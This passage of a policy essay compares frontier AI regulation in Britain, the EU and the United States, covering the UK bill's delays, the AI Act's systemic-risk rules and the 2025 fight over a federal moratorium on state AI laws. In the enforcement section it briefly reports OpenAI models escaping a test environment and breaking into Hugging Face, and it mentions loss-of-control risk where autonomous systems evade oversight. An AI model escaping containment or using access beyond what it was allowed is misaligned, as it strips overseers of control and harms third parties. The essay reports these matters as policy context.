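In February 2025 anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that the bill would not appear before the summer because ministers wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Earlier that month, at the Paris summit, Vice President Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Law Gazette thought he was aiming at the EU but that British ministers would take note. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* places the delay among several moves that commentators saw as attempts to avoid American tariffs.

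Separately, the government consulted in December 2024 on letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and film-makers strongly opposed this. Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how the dispute escalated in mid-2025, when the House of Lords tried to use the data bill to make companies disclose which works they had trained on. Ministers defeated the peers only after weeks of votes and had to promise reports on the subject within nine months.

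In June 2025, as that fight was ending, The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. A government source described the bill as a way to settle the copyright dispute. A frontier-only bill had become a package and been delayed by at least a year, which is very close to what advocates who worry about packages would expect.

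Copyright is a poor explanation for most of the delay, however. Ministers left the bill out of the King's Speech eleven months before they widened it, and in February 2025, while it was still narrow, they reportedly postponed it again to suit the Trump administration. Trump's influence can't explain the first postponement either, because he had not yet won the election.

After the bill was widened, the government put off copyright reform again in March 2026. Ministers could then have separated the frontier rules from copyright and introduced Kyle's short bill, but they did not, which suggests that copyright was not the only thing holding up the rules. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, broke up the department that had been responsible for the bill. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the reorganisation prompted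 questions in the Lords about AI strategy.

By late 2026 ministers were objecting to the frontier rules themselves. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He argued that Britain depends on advanced systems built in the United States and should avoid rules that make them harder to get. Testing had been the core of Kyle's planned bill, but Reynolds rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

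The wish to stay close to Washington, keep access to American models and attract investment therefore probably explains much more of the delay than copyright does. The evidence for 2025 is weak because it comes largely from unnamed sources who spoke to one newspaper and may have had their own reasons to blame Trump. Reynolds's remarks are better evidence because he made them publicly and gave a reason that would apply even to the narrowest possible bill. Copyright may have delayed the bill by some months between June 2025 and March 2026, and it may also have given ministers a respectable reason to postpone legislation they no longer wanted.

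Broad coalitions also had little to do with how copyright got into the bill. Ministers put it there because they had a dispute to settle and the bill was convenient, not because artists had joined AI safety advocates and demanded a clause in return. AI safety advocates would have faced the same problem if they had stayed away from every other cause.

AI safety advocates did campaign on their own. By December 2025 ControlAI, a group that focuses on extinction risk, had persuaded more than 100 MPs and peers to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The bill was very narrow, but the government would not support it (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers said only that they were "exploring" targeted action on national security risks.

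### Frontier powers in a cyber bill

A month later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Copyright had earlier been a reason to broaden the bill, but Narayan used it as a reason not to legislate. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

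Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train on works they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually face a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. Even if Narayan were right about training, copyright law would not make a model safe if an American company trained it in the United States and sold it to British hospitals.

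Within days the government was moving towards legislation by another route. On 12 October it said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) specifically includes loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow.

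Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much more ambitious plan, under which a developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company or a data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, order it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith objected that ministers had introduced these powers at the last stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

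If Smith has read the clause correctly, a bill about hospitals' and utilities' computer systems contained powers that ministers had refused to put in a separate bill. That counts against the claim that frontier rules do best when pursued on their own. But the powers would apply to a developer only through its customers in essential services, and the government would still have to write most of the detail. The powers might not cover a model that helped someone design a pathogen without affecting a power station or a hospital.

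As a warning against more rules, Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain's rate was 7% without any frontier law, so the AI Act can explain at most part of the EU's figure, probably no more than four percentage points. Reynolds's fear of losing access has some basis, but these figures are not evidence that a frontier law would cut Britain off.

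The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, reviewed Britain's position in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concludes that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to access a model, require incident reports or halt a release. The AI Security Institute does respected work, but it is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily.

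The committee, however, wanted a broader strategy than a frontier-only bill. It thought no single approach would be enough, so it also wanted a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and new criminal offences. Narayan had also combined the subjects in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech that moved from intimate images and a social media ban for under-16s to autonomous systems. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". At the end of November Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control, as ABC News reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He offered four principles, beginning with human control, but Khan (2026) notes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he did not commit to new laws.

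Meanwhile, official policy remained that each regulator deals with the uses of AI in its own sector, which Baroness Lloyd, a minister, calls a "context-based approach". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that this works for some problems but also wants compulsory testing of the most powerful models. The EU had the same debate about regulating uses and models but reached a different outcome.

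### How the AI Act came to cover frontier models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It based the proposal on the kind of product safety law that governs toys and lifts. The Act would ban a few uses of AI and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit, policing and border control. A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These were mostly the concerns of AI ethics advocates, and the proposal contained no separate rules for frontier models.

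This approach depends on knowing a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model does not have one. Under the original proposal, whoever turned the model into a high-risk product would have had most of the obligations, and the model's developer might have had very few.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied from 2021 to close this gap, as did prominent AI ethics advocates. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, with support from Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction. The two camps did not need to agree about the future to want duties on developers. AI safety advocates feared what the models might become able to do, while AI ethics advocates did not want large companies to pass responsibility for biased systems to their customers.

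The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious to everyone else. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for its own version of the Act, which would have required every developer of a "foundation model" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The Parliament then had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

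In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove these duties. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France had a national champion to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting to show they would not accept an Act without rules for these models.

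France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block the Act in the Council. A blocking minority takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three had about 47%. But the Council votes on the whole text, so they could not stop the rules for frontier models without also bringing down the bans and the high-risk rules. They settled for changes rather than lose two and a half years of work a few months before the European elections.

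Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They had resolved most of the dispute over models earlier in the week, and spent the last long session mainly on police use of facial recognition. The Act's breadth had made it harder to block. Members of the Parliament had also held up a law with many other provisions to save its frontier clause, which Leicht doubts coalition partners will do.

The clause did get weaker. The Parliament had wanted all developers of foundation models to reduce risks, but the final Act requires this only for the most capable models. Other developers mainly have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The three governments also got their code, although it now helps companies meet binding duties instead of replacing those duties. The governments sought these concessions largely to help their own companies,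 and no ally of the AI safety advocates traded the clause away.

### Systemic risk

The Act calls a frontier model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU, either because of the models' reach or because of their likely harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than catastrophic risk. Helping someone make a bioweapon would certainly qualify, but large-scale discrimination could too.

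The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a language model, engineers estimate that figure as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25. The model is nearly four times over the European threshold but well under the 10^26 that Biden, California and New York chose.

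A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to be included. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria such as their abilities and number of users. That power addresses part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one.

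Leicht used the 10^25 threshold as an example of a demand that had become unworkable by 2025, and by the middle of that year Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above it. A movement may find it hard to change its demands, as Leicht says, but the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, subject to objections from the Parliament and the Council.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants and published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and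 only the last is limited to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter requires a company to examine four dangers in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company sets levels of risk in advance and decides which it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators, and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, before release. If the risk is above the acceptable level, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. As under California's SB 53, the company chooses the acceptable level itself, but the AI Office can challenge its choice.

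The code is stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. It requires a company to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The drafting of the code directly tests whether other concerns crowd out catastrophic ones. The first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination, one of the main concerns of AI ethics advocates, on the main list of systemic risks alongside weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups protested. The dangers that matter most to AI safety advocates stayed on the main list. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about loss of control, was among the experts who led the safety work, which probably helped keep them there.

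The separate chapters also let companies sign some parts of the code without the others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI objected to the copyright rules, so it might not have signed the frontier safety rules if it had been required to accept or reject the whole code. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

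### What the omnibus delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", a set of changes meant to simplify EU technology law. The Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026. If the unpopular parts of a broad law weaken the rest, the frontier rules should have been weakened here.

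| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
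| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus therefore delayed the main high-risk rules by 16 months and the rules for regulated products by a year. It also simplified compliance for smaller organisations, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. The duties for frontier models went ahead on their original dates.

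The delay therefore fell on the high-risk rules, the part of the package closest to the concerns of AI ethics advocates. In Washington, too, Trump's officials had removed equity work and kept testing frontier models, but for different reasons. In the EU, the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and those rules fall on thousands of European businesses, while the frontier rules fall on a few developers, most of them American. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the omnibus from the other side, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels had only postponed the problem. On that view, the high-risk rules could face further cuts. They are also the natural target for anyone who wants to show that the EU is cutting red tape, which may have protected the frontier rules.

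### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model developers have been binding since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require access to them and order changes. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) notes that the office can even order a company to withdraw a model from the market. It can do this only after a model is available or while it investigates one, because the Act does not require a licence before release. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

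Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that these developers must address, along with cybersecurity, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. No American law in force both requires developers to address loss of control and allows fines that large.

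It is less certain whether the AI Office can use these powers well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people. According to Narayan, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical experts. Britain's larger team has to ask companies for the access that the Brussels team can require.

In July 2026, before the powers took effect, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a corporate blog post" and urged the AI Office to be more active.

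A broad law could also give its enforcers too much to do, which would be another version of the claim about political capital. The Act reduces this danger by having the AI Office supervise the models and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be. The delay has not held up the frontier rules, because they do not depend on the national authorities.

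### How far the comparison goes

The EU case is the best evidence so far that frontier rules can enter law as part of a package and stay there. The rules survived opposition from three of the largest member states in 2023, and later the drafting of the code and the omnibus. Britain's frontier bill stalled as a package, but this is much weaker evidence for the opposite view, because the bill had already stalled when it was narrow and ministers later rejected its central provision on its merits.

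Neither case transfers easily to the United States. A British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants, so it does not need to add subjects to win votes. When it fails to legislate, the most likely reason is that ministers changed their minds. In Congress, a bill can have willing sponsors and still fail because it lacks 60 votes in the Senate, so adding subjects might win or lose votes it needs.

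EU procedure favours packages in ways that US procedure does not. Once the Commission proposes a major law, the Parliament and the Council usually pass some version of it. No president can veto the result, and a 41% minority in one chamber cannot hold it up. A new leader cannot cancel it on the first day in office, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order. Undoing the frontier rules would take a new Commission proposal and majorities in both the Parliament and the Council.

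European lawmakers were also regulating mostly foreign companies. France and Germany fought hardest when they thought the rules would hurt their own developers. In the United States, almost every frontier developer is a domestic company with money to spend on elections, so members of Congress face much more of the pressure that the French and German governments felt. Party politics also differ. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with most of the centre-right and centre-left in favour. Combining frontier rules with rules on discrimination did not turn catastrophic risk into one side's cause there, but conservatives in Brussels had never been hostile to AI ethics in the way many Republicans are.

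## The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and the law became the focus of that hostility to AI ethics in the United States. A year later, Republicans in Congress cited it as a reason to block almost all state AI laws, including any on frontier models. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, after an unusually broad coalition campaigned against it.

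### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

SB 24-205 took almost the opposite approach to California's SB 1047, regulating AI systems by their use rather than their size. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. It had no computing threshold and no rules on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The law required developers of these systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, intended or not. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps that count as reasonable care. Developers had to document the risks for their customers. A company using a system had to assess its effects, review it every year, tell people when it had contributed to a decision about them, and let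 them correct their data and appeal. Companies also had to report discrimination to the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

Many businesses thought this went too far. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, feared that the definition of AI could cover all software. The association also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. It called the process "rushed", with some reason, because the sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April 2024 and both houses had approved it by 8 May.

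Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had similar doubts. He signed the bill on 17 May but warned legislators in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

Legislators struggled to agree on the changes. According to the Reason Foundation, a 2025 bill would have exempted small businesses, narrowed the definition of discrimination and delayed the law to 2027, but legislators shelved it that May. Polis called a special session in August, but it only delayed the law to 30 June 2026.

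In April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, accused the state of making companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology".

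On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a much weaker replacement, SB 26-189. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, legislators removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people about automated decisions, and people keep some rights to correct their data and ask a human to reconsider. The attorney general had promised not to enforce the old law in the meantime, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, so Colorado never enforced the original duties.

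Pressure from Washington was one reason for the retreat. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing, links the change to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's attempts to preempt state AI laws. But Polis and local businesses had wanted changes since 2024, before Trump returned to office. Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

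Business groups still object to the weaker version. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. In October 2026, the state still planned to start on 1 January 2027.

### How Colorado became the example

Polis's letter was almost as useful as Colorado's law to people who wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, used both in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* to argue for a single federal policy. Adam Thierer, a fellow there, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws the same year. When House Republicans took up the idea in 2025, Polis's office told the Reason Foundation that he supported a several-year preemption of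 state laws while Congress wrote a national one. Republicans could point to a Democratic governor who had signed a state AI law and wanted Congress to override it.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, framed the dispute in partisan terms. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as saying that Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI police". He also said that Newsom had vetoed a California bill because it was too left-wing even for him. Cruz most likely meant SB 1047, though Newsom vetoed other AI bills too. If so, he was grouping a bill that covered only frontier models and had no equity provisions with Colorado's law.

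Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination made it easier to present all state AI laws as a project of the left, which gives some support to the worry about partisan coding. But AI safety advocates could not have avoided this by staying out of broad coalitions. Colorado's legislators passed the law separately, and its main supporters were not campaigning for frontier rules. An AI safety group that had never worked with anyone on bias would have faced the same argument from Cruz.

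Colorado was also only one of many examples. In a May 2025 essay, Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier based their case for preemption on the number of state AI bills, which they put at 1,000. Other supporters complained more generally about Democratic states. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, named California and New York but not Colorado, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

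### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed by one vote in May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, general laws that did not single out AI, and criminal penalties.

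*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concluded that federal preemption would curb frontier laws such as the RAISE Act, along with laws on discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes. The exception for criminal penalties would not have exempted the RAISE Act or SB 53, because both rely on civil fines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified those two and a Michigan bill as the most significant frontier bills then before state legislatures.

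Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Every provision in such a bill has to concern the budget, so Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. He later tied the condition to a new $500 million fund, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the wording still put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

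Under the Senate version, a state could in principle have refused the money and kept its laws, so it was a less certain threat to frontier AI laws than the House version. The size of the threat would have depended largely on whether Cantwell was right about the larger fund.

### Who opposed it

Opposition grew after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted against it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Colorado's attorney general was one of them, which put him on the opposite side from Polis.

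Republican officials had their own state laws to protect. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas risked losing broadband money over a broad AI law that its Republican governor had just signed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo new protections for children, and that the legislature could not act again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote on behalf of the 17 governors that they supported Trump's AI ambitions but opposed losing their power to protect citizens.

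Outside government, child safety groups, unions, songwriters, churches and civil liberties groups campaigned against the provision, as did the Future of Life Institute and ARI. Amodei wrote an article opposing the moratorium and asking for a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reports that AI ethics advocate Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute welcomed his intervention.

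### Whose pressure mattered

Democrats held 47 of the Senate's 100 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the provision. Before the vote, The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the provision's most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If Cruz won over one of them, the vote would tie at 50 to 50 and the amendment to remove the provision would fail.

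On Sunday 29 June, Senator Ted Cruz won Senator Marsha Blackburn's support for a deal on the moratorium on state AI laws, but it lasted only about a day. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's account for The Verge, gives most of the credit for its collapse to Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's circle. On Monday morning they began urging Bannon's audience to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty", and Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had contacted Senate offices 9,000 times. Bannon told Blackburn by phone that his audience would support her if she backed out, and Davis asked Trump's team to keep the president quiet.

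Blackburn announced at about eight that evening that she was withdrawing. An hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to strike the moratorium, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them. Trump never made the statement that the moratorium's supporters were hoping for. At about four in the morning almost every Republican gave up, including Cruz, who voted to remove his own provision. The 99 to 1 vote therefore exaggerates the opposition, because once the moratorium was sure to fail, almost none of its supporters wanted to be on the losing side.

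Bannon and Davis had an incentive to claim credit for the victory, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. But Republican staff and technology lobbyists gave Nguyen the same account, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had itself campaigned against the moratorium. Leicht also thought PauseAI's contribution had been tiny compared with Bannon's.

The phone calls probably explain the timing better than the result. AP describes weeks of work by governors, state legislators, conservative think tanks and children's groups, which had already weakened support. Collins was also unlikely to have been following Bannon's lead. The calls might have achieved much less if Hawley, Paul and Johnson had not already been opposed, or if Democrats had been divided.

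Few of these people were thinking about catastrophic risk. They talked about children, artists, states' rights and the power of technology companies. Greene came closest when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. State laws on frontier AI survived mainly because people with other concerns defended states' right to pass AI laws of any kind.

### What Cruz offered Blackburn

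Blackburn had been looking for a compromise before that weekend. Axios (2025) reported on 26 June that she had privately proposed a two-year moratorium with exceptions for existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and child safety. These exceptions would not have covered SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither was law yet, but the moratorium would have delayed them for only two years.

The deal with Cruz set the moratorium at five years. It exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn particularly wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

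But Cruz added the condition that a law qualified only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain why the laws Blackburn cared about would probably have lost their protection as a result. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI companies, so its burden on them is disproportionate almost by definition. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to go to court over the exceptions.

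Supporters read the text differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that all the listed laws were already exempt as "generally applicable" laws, and that the new wording only made this explicit. Bullock's later commentary, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means.

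Neither reading would have protected frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to AI developers, so they are not general laws, and catastrophic risk was not on the list of subjects. News From The States reported that the draft still banned laws that aimed to regulate AI models. For states that accepted the money, a five-year ban would have lasted until 2030.

### Did the allies settle?

Blackburn, one of the Senate's best-known critics of the moratorium, agreed to it once she thought her own causes were safe, which is what advocates who worry about coalitions predict. Nothing suggests that she asked for an exception for laws on frontier AI.

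The Center for American Progress quotes her as explaining her withdrawal by saying that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. If Congress had passed those two laws, she could have voted for preemption without any rules for frontier developers.

The organised groups, by contrast, opposed the deal when they could have stayed quiet and hoped that its exceptions would work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their reactions from the one day the deal lasted. Common Sense Media, the children's group that later supported SB 53, said that the senators had written the text without its input and urged them to reject it. The Writers Guild of America East, a dockworkers' union and a coalition of more than 130 organisations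 also opposed it.

Their statements are weaker evidence of loyalty than they appear. The child safety groups mostly objected that the exceptions would fail to protect children, and the dockworkers objected that the deal contained nothing for workers. Neither complaint shows what a group would have done if Cruz had offered it an exception that worked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, came closer to defending frontier laws because it opposed any moratorium on state AI regulation.

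ARI also argued from its partners' concerns, even though it had a strong interest in preserving frontier laws. Its statement in the committee's collection warned that the deal would leave many child safety laws, and even the ELVIS Act, under the moratorium. This was a sensible way to win back Blackburn, whose vote mattered most. It also meant that ARI used its influence to argue about children and musicians, although in this case that work protected frontier laws too.

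Cruz's condition may have kept the coalition together. If he had given Blackburn unconditional exceptions for children and artists, she would have had less reason to change her mind, and critics would have had fewer arguments to persuade her with. The episode supports Leicht's view that one partner can be won over with concessions, but it doesn't show how many of the others would have followed.

### The defence bill and Trump's order

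In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for a single federal standard. The opposition was again broad. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* describes objections from Bannon, from Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, and from Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who called the plan "an insult to voters". In early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

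Trump then acted alone, signing an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he used indirect methods. As CSIS describes it, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider overriding conflicting state rules with a national standard for disclosures about AI models. Such a standard could have displaced much of SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure.

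Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's. He argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers to avoid different results for different groups. A draft leaked in November had also attacked SB 53, so his staff had at least considered using a law that covers only frontier models as a second example.

Trump also told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws conflicting with his policy. The proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Once again, the exceptions included child safety but not catastrophic risk. They applied only to the proposed federal law, so the task force could still sue a state over a child safety law.

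| Proposal | Length | Main exceptions | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May 2025 | 10 years | General laws, laws that help AI adoption, criminal penalties | Blocked |
| Senate committee text, June 2025 | 10 years, as a condition of broadband money | General laws, laws that help AI adoption | Blocked in states that took the money |
| Blackburn's private offer, June 2025 | 2 years | Existing AI laws, civil lawsuits, child safety | Blocked, since neither was yet law |
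| Cruz-Blackburn deal, 29 June 2025 | 5 years, as a condition of broadband money | Child safety, likeness and other general laws, if not too burdensome for AI | Blocked in states that took the money |
| Trump's instructions for a federal law, December 2025 | No limit stated | Child safety, data centres, state governments' own use of AI | Not exempt by name |

Trump offered the child safety exception after two defeats in Congress in which child safety had been one of his opponents' best arguments. Removing that argument made political sense for him. The exception did not come from a bargain between allies, and AI safety advocates working alone would have faced the same offer with fewer allies to help them resist it.

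The administration's first lawsuit under this policy was against Colorado, although SB 53 had been in force for almost four months by then. Colorado's law may have diverted federal attention from frontier laws for a while, because a constitutional case about race and sex was easier to bring and more popular with Trump's supporters than one about safety frameworks. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that a federal proposal still singled out the Colorado law in July 2026, two months after its repeal.

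### What bias laws cost and what the coalition saved

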